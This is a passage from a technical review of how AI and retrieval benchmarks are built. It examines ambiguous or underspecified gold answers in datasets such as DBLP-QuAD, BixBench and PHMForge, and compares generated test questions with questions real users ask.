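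Li and colleagues took the answers from public datasets when those already had labels. Twenty tasks involve predicting how much longer a machine will last, and another 20 involve identifying its fault. (One passage puts these two categories at 60 tasks, but the detailed counts add up to 40.) One dataset simulates aircraft engines running until they fail, so each engine's remaining life is known and predictions can be checked against it. The transformer task's characteristic form doesn't provide a recorded outcome for the next work order.

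For the 20 tasks about costs and safety rules, an expert worked out each answer from published literature and standards. A second expert worked out the answer independently, and Li and colleagues kept the task only if the two answers matched. This procedure can detect ambiguous wording as well as mistakes, because two experts may interpret an ambiguous task differently. It will miss an ambiguity if both experts make the same assumption.

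The other 39 tasks are about engine and battery health, and most have multiple-choice or category labels as answers. Before release, an expert completed every task in the benchmark with the available tools.

Two experts rated a sample of 30 of the 75 tasks for realism, difficulty and correctness of the answer. Their ratings differed by at least two points on a four-point scale for seven tasks. Li and colleagues revised six of these and replaced the other. If the remaining 45 tasks were similar, the experts would have disagreed as much on about ten of them. Li and colleagues report no agreement figures for the 24 battery tasks, which they added later.

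Some underspecified tasks remained. Two Claude models failed both battery tasks about costs, which Li and colleagues attribute to vague wording that didn't give a budget. They also wrote each battery task in two ways, one in an operator's informal language ("Battery 5") and one with exact terms ("B0005"). Claude Opus 4.6 with tools passed 80.6% of attempts with the informal wording and 91.7% with the exact wording. When it had to rely on document search instead, it passed 48.6% with the informal wording and 73.6% with the exact wording. Exact references seem to help even when the task is the same.

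| | ScenarioGeneratorAgent | PHMForge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4 to 7 minutes of computing for 50 tasks, without a saved profile | Several hundred hours of experts' time for 99 tasks |
| Coverage | Tested on transformers, but intended for any equipment with suitable data and tools | Eight classes of equipment with public datasets |
| Reference for marking | Description of a correct response | Mostly labels, values or categories, with sources |
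| Certainty of the answer | Not tested | Dataset labels or two matching expert derivations for most tasks |

The cost figures leave out the work of building the tools and collecting the data. PHMForge's method also depends on good public datasets, and none of its current tasks are about pumps. A company with its own pump records could generate tasks with ScenarioGeneratorAgent much sooner than it could assemble labelled failures and a panel of experts.

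PHMForge's answers are more certain, but Li and colleagues warn that some come from the same algorithms that the agents can use as tools, which could favour agents that use those tools. The experts also revised or rejected tasks that the tools couldn't solve, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether an agent recognises that no tool is suitable.

Li and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.0 rate the same 30 tasks as the experts. Its agreement with the experts' consensus, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 among the experts. It tended to overrate realism and underrate difficulty. The ScenarioGeneratorAgent study used a different model and different tasks, but this result is a reason to be cautious about quality scores that depend mainly on a language model.

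Experts can also write general rules and let a program turn them into many questions. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,690 multiple-choice questions made this way from 118 maintenance rules. If a rule applies when C and either A or B are true, the program writes separate questions about A with C and B with C. Most questions ask for the most relevant action. The correct option is one of the rule's actions, and the wrong ones come from the rules least similar to it.

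This gives every question a single gold answer with little extra work, and makes a second correct option less likely than in PubHealthBench, where the wrong options came from nearby text. A second correct option is still possible, because an action from a dissimilar rule might also be sensible. Nine practitioners averaged 45% on their test, which included 12 questions that none of them answered correctly. Leading language models chose the gold answer on 10 of those 12, which suggests that most of the 12 questions were difficult rather than wrong.

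## Computed answers that the question does not fix

Even when a program computes the gold answer, the question can be answerable without the data, underspecified or dependent on knowledge that is not provided. DBLP-QuAD 2.0 takes its gold answers from database queries, and BixBench takes them from code that analyses biological data. In both, as in UFK-M, the code runs and returns a result, but someone who reads only the question often cannot reach the same result.

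### Ten rows out of many

DBLP is a public bibliography of computer science that also exists as a knowledge graph. *DBLP QuAD 2.0* (2025) presents a benchmark of 5,000 questions about authors, publications, venues and citations in this graph, each paired with a SPARQL query. The queries were taken from DBLP query logs, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, then wrote a question for each.

In *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution*, Fitch (2026) used the 1,000 test questions to evaluate NLKGQ, a system that turns English into SPARQL. NLKGQ's scores depended on the copy of the graph, the database server and the wording of the questions, so Fitch examined the benchmark itself.

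Of the 1,000 reference queries, 998 contain a LIMIT, which caps the number of rows returned, nearly always at ten. But 723 of the queries don't sort the results first, so the database can return any ten rows that qualify. The web standards body W3C warns in its SPARQL standard that selecting part of the results is not useful unless their order is predictable. Another 255 queries sort the results but have a tie at the cutoff, so the database can return different tied rows each time.

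The pump table shows how a tie does this:

```
SELECT pump FROM seal_failures
ORDER BY failures DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The query sorts the pumps by failures, highest first, and keeps one row. P-2 and P-3 both had five failures, so one database engine may return P-2 and another P-3, with both following the query correctly. According to the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, LIMIT gives an unpredictable subset of the rows unless the sort order is unique.

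The result can vary even within one engine. In *Unexpected behaviour of ORDER BY and LIMIT/OFFSET*, Blagojevic describes sorting seven employees by department and displaying them three at a time. One employee, Meggie, never appeared. The PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane replied that Meggie and Marge were in the same department, so the database could put either first, and the order could depend on which rows the query requested.

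Adding the pump's name as a second sort key would make the query return P-2 every time. The gold answer would then be repeatable but still not determinate, because nothing in the question "Which pump had the most seal failures in 2025?" favors P-2.

An arbitrary selection also distorts the score. Suppose n publications answer a question and the reference contains k of them. A system that returns all n has a recall of 1 and a precision of k/n, so

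F1 = 2k / (n + k)

If 200 publications are correct but the reference lists only 10, an answer listing all 200 gets an F1 of about 0.10. A system can score higher by ending its query with LIMIT 10, if the query is similar enough to the reference query for the database to pick the same rows. Fitch suggests that this helped the benchmark creators' system, which saw example queries and scored 57.74%. That system also had help matching names to DBLP entries, so comparing its score with others does not isolate this effect.

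*GRASP* (2025), which describes another system for writing SPARQL, reports the same problem from tests on several knowledge graphs. Some of the system's queries differed from the reference only in the LIMIT but received an unfairly low F1.

### Names, wording and missing citations

The questions refer to authors by name, while the reference queries identify them by URI, a unique identifier in the form of a web address. Many authors in DBLP share a name, and the question often doesn't include enough information to tell them apart.

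Other questions don't match their queries. Some ask who wrote a publication, but the query uses a relation that also covers editors. Fitch found a similar mismatch in a separate test set of 100 questions about SemOpenAlex, another graph of scientific publications. Seven of these ask for "papers that X and Y published". Most readers would expect papers that X and Y wrote together, but the reference queries return every paper by either of them. NLKGQ got two of the seven wrong because it interpreted them as most readers would.

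Fitch blames much of the ambiguity in DBLP-QuAD 2.0 on the small model that worded the questions, but a larger model may not be enough to fix it. For the revised DBLP-QuAD 3.1, Fitch had Claude rewrite every question to express the query's intent, then amended 547 questions that left out columns, ordering or scope. The order of the description suggests that the amendments were to Claude's versions. If so, a much stronger model still omitted part of the query from more than half of the questions.

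Another 122 reference queries only return a URI or text already in the question. These questions are narrow, but a system can answer them without opening the database, which is also the main weakness of generic questions.

The clearest case of absent knowledge is a set of 211 questions that need citation data. The benchmark's instructions specify a DBLP download that contains no citations, and they don't mention the combined download that includes citations from OpenCitations, a separate project. On the specified download, a SPARQL query that counts a paper's citations would return zero, because SPARQL treats a missing relation as a pattern with no matches, whereas SQL fails on a missing column. Even the combined download is incomplete, because only about 71% of DBLP's publications have the identifier that links them to OpenCitations.

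### From 17.5% to 79.0%

NLKGQ's F1 was 17.5% on DBLP-QuAD 2.0 and 79.0% on Fitch's revision. Fitch also tested two ways of describing the graph to the language model. One used DBLP's own vocabulary, and the other used clearer terms, which a program translated back into DBLP's vocabulary before running the query. In this table, "Match" is the share of questions for which the system returned every reference row, with or without extra rows.

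| Benchmark | Vocabulary | Match (%) | Exact match (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | DBLP's own | 43.0 | 10.7 | 23.0 |
| 2.0 | Clearer terms | 52.9 | 11.3 | 17.5 |
| 2.0, reference results saved once | Clearer terms | 57.6 | 20.1 | 17.3 |
| 3.1 | DBLP's own | 74.9 | 56.0 | 62.3 |
| 3.1 | Clearer terms | 89.9 | 81.3 | 79.0 |

Fitch attributes most of the 61.5-point gap in F1 to the non-deterministic references, and the rest to the rewritten questions and added URIs. No experiment separates these effects, and the two versions differ in many ways. Fitch removed the LIMIT from 954 queries and added conditions such as a year or venue to 305, to keep their full results from being too long. The revision also corrected faulty queries, replaced the 122 that returned part of the question, and added a URI to 266 questions. The URIs make those questions clearer but also easier, because a system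 no longer has to work out which author is meant.

The Match scores allow a rough check on the attribution. A complete and correct answer contains the reference's ten rows, whichever ones were selected, so arbitrary selections should have little effect on Match once the reference results are saved. With saved results, NLKGQ matched 57.6% of the references. If full references had given it full marks on all of those questions, its F1 would have been at least 57.6%, about 40 points higher than it was. Those 40 points are roughly two thirds of the gap, which is consistent with Fitch's claim of "most". The other third presumably came from the other changes, as did much of the rise in Match from 57.6% to 89.9%.

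In the third row of the table, the average F1 (17.3%) is lower than the share of exact matches (20.1%). This shouldn't be possible, because an exact match should have an F1 of 100%. The discrepancy may arise because the two measures treat empty results differently.

Fitch built both NLKGQ and the revised benchmark, so the repairs could unintentionally favour the system. According to Fitch, the repairs followed the intent of the reference queries, not NLKGQ's outputs, and a log records each change. Testing other systems on both versions would be a better check. *GRASP* reports an F1 of 51.0%, but this can't serve as such a check because it comes from 50 questions in the original DBLP-QuAD, a different set.

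The faults in version 2.0 also reversed a comparison on F1. Switching to the clearer terms raised Match from 43.0% to 52.9% but lowered F1 from 23.0% to 17.5%, because fuller answers contained more rows missing from the reference. On version 3.1, the clearer terms did better on every measure, so a developer who relied on F1 in version 2.0 would have rejected an improvement.

### Questions written from analysis code

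BixBench tests whether AI agents can analyse biological data. Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues (2025, *Announcing BixBench*) collected 53 real analyses from experts, each with a hypothesis, the data and the expert's code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote several questions about each analysis. Analysts then approved, rejected or edited the questions, and a language model removed duplicates, leaving 296 questions. A later audit counted 205 questions in the benchmark.

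When the company Phylo tested its agent, Biomni Lab, it traced many of the failures to the benchmark, even though the computed answers and human review should have made the questions reliable. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) describes how the company and several experts sampled questions, dropped some of the faulty ones and corrected others to produce a set of 50 called BixBench-Verified-50.

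The experts had revised 17 of the 50. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks these revisions down into 24 issues. Three were errors in the reference analysis, such as treating a gene as protein-coding when it isn't. The other 21 were incomplete instructions, which fall roughly into four groups.

| What the question left out | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Method, software or settings | 9 | How many principal components to compute |
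| Which data to include | 6 | Whether "benign" variants include "likely benign" ones |
| Meaning of a measure | 5 | Whether "sites" means places in the genome or rows of data |
| Format of the answer | 1 | Decimal or percentage |

Principal component analysis condenses a large table into fewer new columns, called components. The reference code for one question computed 100 components, but the question didn't specify how many to compute. An agent that chose 10 would pass less information to any later step and could get a different result without making a mistake.

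Another question required a "KEGG enrichment" analysis, which tests whether the genes affected by a condition belong to particular biological pathways. One standard method checks whether a pathway's genes are over-represented in a list of significantly affected genes. Another ranks all the genes and checks whether the pathway's genes cluster near the top or bottom. Both methods are reasonable, but they can identify different pathways.

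A single question can leave several choices open. One question asked for the average density of CpG sites, places in DNA where the base C is followed by G. It didn't specify whether to calculate one density for the whole genome or average the densities of the chromosomes, or whether to include chromosomes with no sites. Suppose a genome has three chromosomes, with 100 sites in 10 million bases, 10 sites in 5 million, and none in 5 million. The density of the whole genome is 5.5 sites per million bases, or 7.3 if the chromosome with no sites is excluded. The average of the chromosome densities is 4, or 6 with the same exclusion.

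| Sites per million bases (invented data) | Whole genome | Average of chromosomes |
|---|---|---|
| All chromosomes | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Only chromosomes with sites | 7.3 | 6.0 |

The question has four defensible answers, and the code produces one of them. In general, let D be the data, c a complete set of analysis choices, and f(D, c) the result. If P(q) contains every set of choices that the question q allows, then

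A(q) = {f(D, c) : c ∈ P(q)}

The gold answer is f(D, c*), where c* stands for the choices in the expert's code. Rerunning the code reproduces this answer but doesn't test whether the other permitted choices lead to the same one. The question only has to state the choices that change the result.

Tu and colleagues suggest that benchmark creators overlook such gaps because their own choices seem obvious to them. This explanation is plausible for BixBench because Claude had the whole analysis when it wrote the questions, but left some of the analysis choices out of them. A model that writes from a passage may know too little about the alternatives.

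At least one of the 21 issues is doubtful, because the experts added an instruction to report a decimal rather than a percentage although the LLM judge already accepted both. But Phylo deliberately left out details that a competent expert should be able to fill in. This is reasonable if experts would agree on them, since choosing a suitable method is part of the skill BixBench is meant to test. It doesn't work for the two kinds of enrichment analysis, because a competent expert could choose either.

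### How much the repairs raised scores

Agents did much better on the verified questions. Biomni Lab scored 52.2% on the full benchmark and 88.7% on the verified set, while Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 39.5% and 65.3%. Phylo takes this as confirmation that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the earlier failures.

Some of the increase probably came from the choice of questions. Revising 17 of 50 questions can raise a score by at most 34 percentage points, and only if the agent failed all 17 before and passed them all afterwards, but Biomni Lab's score rose by 36.5 points. With so few questions, chance could account for the extra 2.5 points, but dropping faulty questions very likely helped too. Comparing scores on the original and revised wording of the same 50 questions would separate the effect of rewording from the effect of question choice.

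*Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50* later reported that agents scored close to the maximum. This suggests that few of the remaining questions are badly underspecified, unless the agents happen to make the same unstated assumptions as the experts.

### Checking the question as well as the code

GTSQA checked its questions by running each query over the whole graph. The faults in DBLP-QuAD 2.0 and BixBench warrant four more checks.

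| Check | What a developer can do | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable ordering | Run the query without LIMIT and look for ties at the cutoff | P-2 and P-3 tie for the most failures, so the question should ask for both |
| Unique identifiers | Search the data for everything with the same name | If two halls each have a pump called P-2, the question should name the hall |
| Archived data | Save the data, the software version and the reference results | A later correction to the 2025 records would otherwise change the answer |
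| Every relevant choice stated | Change each choice in the code and see whether the answer changes | If leaving out minor leaks changes the total, the question should say whether they count |

Archiving the graph is the easiest of these. *DBLP-QuAD DBLP Dump* (2023) is a 2.8-gigabyte copy of the exact graph used for the first DBLP-QuAD. DBLP-QuAD 2.0 has no archived copy and doesn't specify the database software. Fitch plans to release scripts that rebuild the graph from permanent archives, but 28 questions in version 3.1 also query live outside databases, so their answers can still change.

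Stating every relevant choice is the hardest, because the developer has to think of the alternatives. Someone who has not seen the code can help by answering from the question and data alone, much as the second expert did for PHMForge. If their answer differs from the gold answer, the question may leave a choice unstated.

Language models can also do part of this work. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, a tool that gives a model the question, the reference code and the scoring program and asks it to look for inconsistencies. Five models together found 20 of the 24 issues in BixBench-Verified-50 for less than $15, while the best single model found 13. Several of the paper's authors work at Phylo, but the experts had made their revisions without using BenchGuard.

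All five models also flagged a question that the experts had left unrevised. Its reference code removes two samples, KL3 and WL3, which the question doesn't mention. An agent given only the question and the data can't know to exclude them, though the code's author may have had a good reason to do so.

The models also raised many minor or debatable points. Of 272 findings that didn't match the experts' revisions, Tu and colleagues judged only 24 to be strong signs of an inconsistency, and those 24 covered five separate problems. One person sorted through all the findings in less than an hour.

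## Generated questions compared with what people ask

A question that states every choice affecting its answer is clearer, but also longer and more formal than what most people type. A benchmark of such questions may therefore misrepresent how well a system will serve its users. Several studies have tested this by running the same systems on generated questions and on questions from people.

### What students asked a faculty chatbot

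Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot that answers students' questions from the web pages and PDFs of a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. They generated 1,851 questions with the default settings of Gemini Notebook, Google's tool for asking questions about documents. Before the chatbot launched, they also asked students what they had recently needed to know for their studies. After removing duplicates, they had 322 questions from 89 students.

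A generated question might be "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote "Session end date?" or just "Timetable?"

| | Generated | From students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Sources (pages or documents) that hold the answers | 165 | 53 |
| Share of questions that the top three sources answer | 15.1% | 44.4% |
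| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Questions about internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Questions that no single source answers | 0% | 49% |

The difference in sources is partly due to the number of questions. Only 165 of the students' questions had a source, and a smaller set of questions will draw on fewer pages. A random sample of 165 generated questions would draw on at most about 107 sources, still twice as many as the students' questions did.

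Kucia and Gawlik then tested three search systems on both sets. Two compare embeddings, and the third, a hybrid, also matches keywords. Each score is the share of questions for which the right source was among the first five results.

| Search system | Generated (%) | From students (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, embeddings | 82.0 | 52.7 | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, embeddings | 84.9 | 54.5 | 1.57 |
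| Qdrant, hybrid | 89.6 | 52.7 | 2.70 |

A developer who had only the generated questions would choose the hybrid. It has no clear advantage on the students' questions, so a developer who had those could choose ChromaDB, which is eight times as fast. The hybrid trails the best system by only three questions out of 165, and leads it by one when only the first result is counted, although Kucia and Gawlik write that the ranking inverts.

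On the students' questions, the paper reports identical scores for the hybrid and ChromaDB on all five measures, which would be a surprising coincidence for two different search methods. If one row is a copying error, the hybrid's true score could be higher or lower.

The drop of about 30 points or more from one set to the other is much firmer evidence. The mix of topics alone doesn't explain it, because scores dropped in six of the seven largest topics the two sets share. Giving more weight to generated questions about popular topics would therefore not close the gap. The difference in size between the sets doesn't explain it either, because the hybrid never scored below 82.4% in 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions.

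The students' questions are also a poor test of search in one respect. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would score 54.5% on them, as much as the best real system, but only 23.3% on the generated questions.

These results come from 89 students at one faculty, some of whom contributed several questions. People may write less in a survey than to a chatbot that might answer them, and the time of year presumably affected how many asked about exam dates. Kucia and Gawlik also used only one generator with its default settings, though a developer could ask for shorter questions or more about timetables.

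### Shorter generated questions are not enough

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compares 1,000 real queries from the search logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia with three sets of 1,000 generated ones. For one set, a model rewrote the generated questions as shorter keyword phrases, such as "impressionism French painting 19th-century style". Real users typed queries like "Human anatomy".

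The rewritten queries still gave different results from the real ones. Hussain and Nielbo compared a hybrid search with a more expensive method, in which a language model writes an imaginary answer and the system searches for similar text. On the real queries, the share for which the search found documents was 14.2 percentage points higher with the expensive method. On the keyword phrases, the difference was 32.9 points, so a developer who relied on those phrases would overestimate the benefit of the expensive method.

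The paper's main contrast is larger but less convincing. It states that generated queries suggest over 90% of searches need a language model, compared with 27.8% for real queries. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which the hybrid found nothing. Measured the same way, the figure for the keyword phrases would be only about 40%.

Keyword matching helped real users of the encyclopedia, unlike in Warsaw. Hybrid search, which combines keywords and embeddings, found documents for 72.2% of their queries, compared with 62.6% for embeddings alone. Hussain and Nielbo explain that encyclopedia users often name a topic, which keyword search can match directly to an article. A student who types "Session end date?" may not use the words on the relevant page. The same kind of search therefore doesn't always work best for short questions, and a developer needs questions from the system's own users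 to find out which kind works best for them.

### Ranking search settings and ranking models

Several comparisons found that generated questions can still rank systems in the same order as human-made benchmarks. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, examined when this works. They took four datasets with about 100 human questions each and had GPT-4o write another 100 per dataset from the same documents.

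- SQuAD has questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles, with very short answers.
- ASQA has deliberately ambiguous questions, with long answers that cover the different meanings.
- Launchpad and Sales have real questions that people put to two internal chatbots at the software company Pega.

In the first experiment, van Elburg and colleagues used the same language model throughout and varied the search. One version passed the model a single chunk of text, another up to five, and two more up to ten. In the second experiment, they kept the search settings the same and compared five language models.

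They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ. If C pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Four systems make six pairs, so one swapped pair lowers τ to (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

For the search settings, τ averaged 0.84 with BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with the gold answer, and 0.67 with two other measures of similarity to the gold answer. For the language models, agreement varied widely between datasets and measures, and τ was sometimes negative. Van Elburg and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because each ranking included so few systems.

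The first of their two explanations is that the generated and human questions set different tasks. Except on SQuAD, the generated questions were more specific. For example, a person asked how many state parks Virginia has, while GPT-4o asked which award an actor won at a particular film festival in 2009. Specific questions leave less room for different answers, so they may fail to show differences between models that matter on open questions. This specificity mattered less in the search experiment, which used one model throughout and so produced answers similar in style.

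The second is that GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions and gold answers that it wrote itself. The gold answers can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use them. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) found some separate evidence of such an advantage in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*. Search systems built on GPT models tended to do better on queries that GPT-4 had written, although the overall rankings still agreed moderately to highly. The study had only 51 real queries and 31 generated ones.

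No one has directly tested either explanation, though a simple test could be to have a different model write the questions. The human benchmark is also not a neutral standard, because its gold answers for Launchpad and Sales are chatbot answers that an expert edited, and they may favour models that write like those chatbots.

The search settings were also easy to rank, because systems that received more text did better on both kinds of question on most datasets and measures. Almost any reasonable set of questions would show that one chunk is too few. Warsaw's choice between embeddings and a hybrid depends much more on how people word their questions. Van Elburg and colleagues' result therefore supports using generated questions to decide how much text to retrieve, but not necessarily to choose a search method.

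### Questions from hyena researchers

A third study, *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad, 2026), used knowledge graphs instead of documents. In it, 14 language models turned questions into database queries, with up to two corrections from a researcher.

Pusch and colleagues designed the first nine questions from the structure of a graph of mathematical software, datasets and their authors. Thirteen models answered seven to nine correctly, and the fourteenth answered five. Biologists who study spotted hyenas in Tanzania wrote the next five questions before the graph of their data existed. Two models answered all five correctly, and six got none right. Gemma 3 fell from eight out of nine to zero out of five.

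These sets are so small that if a model gets none of five questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 0% to 43%. The sets also differed in more than who wrote them, because the experts' questions concerned another graph and all five asked for a proportion, which most of the designed questions did not. No language model wrote the designed questions, so this comparison does not test generated questions. It does show that models with similar scores on one set can differ greatly on another.

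Some of the difficulty came from unstated definitions. One question asks what proportion of cubs had "philopatric" fathers, meaning males that stay in the clan where they were born. In one example, a model compared each father's birth clan with his current clan. This wrongly includes a male that left, fathered a cub elsewhere and came back, so the researcher told the model to check that each father had never changed clan. Only one of the 14 models got this question right at first, and seven did after corrections. The biologists share a definition that gives the question one answer, but it is ambiguous to someone who has only the question and the graph.

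Designed questions can also be ambiguous. No model correctly answered "Which software packages share the same authors?" on the first attempt, and only three did after corrections. Pusch and colleagues' reference query matches packages with identical author lists, but a reader could reasonably include packages that share only one author.

### Why real questions are hard to mark

People leave out what they expect the listener to know. As Huang and colleagues point out, shared context usually settles the meaning in conversation, but a benchmark removes that context. A student might sensibly ask a faculty chatbot "Timetable?", but as a benchmark question it is underspecified because the gold answer depends on the student's course and year.

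Many real questions cannot be scored, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them in place of generated ones. Kucia and Gawlik had to leave 157 of their 322 student questions unscored because these needed personal details or live data, or were too vague to match to one source. Only 47% of the questions about class schedules, the most popular topic, had a single source. The scores for student questions therefore cover only the half that were easiest to mark.

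Questions about databases can be just as open. In *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL*, Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi (2026) classified 95 of the 209 questions in BEAVER, a benchmark based on company databases, as open-ended. They give the example of a request for "sales trends", which an analyst could answer by week or by month. On these 95 questions, an LLM judge gave their system's queries an average of 9.00 out of 10 and the human-written gold queries 8.85. But when the judge compared the two directly, it preferred the gold query 61% of the time and the system's query 28%. A strict comparison with the gold answer would evidently reject some good alternatives, but that doesn't mean every alternative is as good as the gold answer.

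Adding the missing details to a question makes the answer possible to grade, but it also removes the task of handling an incomplete question. A system that answers "When does the winter exam session end for first-year students?" may still be unable to handle "Session end date?"

### Using both kinds of question

Kucia and Gawlik propose using both generated questions and questions from users. In their checklist, the developer first uses a generated set to test whether the system can find material throughout the collection. The developer then collects 50 to 100 questions from intended users and compares the two sets by topic, length, sources and the share that can be answered from the documents. The final choice of search method should suit the users' questions, and the system needs rules for when to refuse a question or pass it to a person.

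Generated questions with determinate answers can test whether a system finds and uses a fact when the request is clear. They take little enough work to generate that they can cover rarely visited pages, and a wrong answer usually indicates a fault in the system. They don't show how often users will need those pages or how users will phrase their questions.

User questions can show which subjects matter, how much people leave out and how often the data contain no answer. A sample of 100 is enough to show that half the questions need live data, but too small to distinguish systems with similar accuracy. If only 50 of the questions can be graded and a system gets about half of those right, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 14 percentage points.

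Questions without a single gold answer can still be useful if the developer decides in advance which responses are acceptable. For "Timetable?", a system could link to the main schedule page or ask which course the student means, but it should not invent a timetable. A developer can also keep both a vague and a precise version of a question. At the pump plant, an engineer might type "P-2 seals?", which tests whether the system recognises that the engineer could mean failures, spare parts or the next replacement. The precise version could be "How many times did the seal on P-2 fail in 2025?", which has the answer five and tests whether the system can find the record.

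### What remains untested for databases

The Warsaw, Danish and Pega studies used questions generated from documents. The hyena study used graphs, but people wrote both sets of questions. None of the four studies compared questions derived from a database with the questions people ask of it, so they don't show whether such questions would predict real use better or worse.

Questions generated from tables may have some of the same problems. For *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026) built 2,559 questions from the tables of Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office. A program chose the type of query, the tables and the columns at random, GPT-4.1 suggested a question for each query, and four of the office's experts checked that every question matched its query. This check doesn't show whether anyone would ask the question. The random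 selection also wasn't based on what people ask about most, and neither was Gemini Notebook's when it spread its questions over 165 sources.

Even the check on wording may have missed an ambiguity. One question asks for the average number of students attending small Roman Catholic primary schools during 2003 and 2004. The gold answer is 13,755, the average of the two yearly totals. Many readers would expect an average per school, which would be below 101 because "small" means fewer than 101 pupils.

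Query logs could help developers choose what the questions should be about. Akgül and colleagues used about 500,000 past queries from a single database at Amazon to work out how its tables were related. A developer could use such a log to generate more questions about the tables people consult most. But the log would contain SQL written by people who knew the database, not the questions a newcomer would type.
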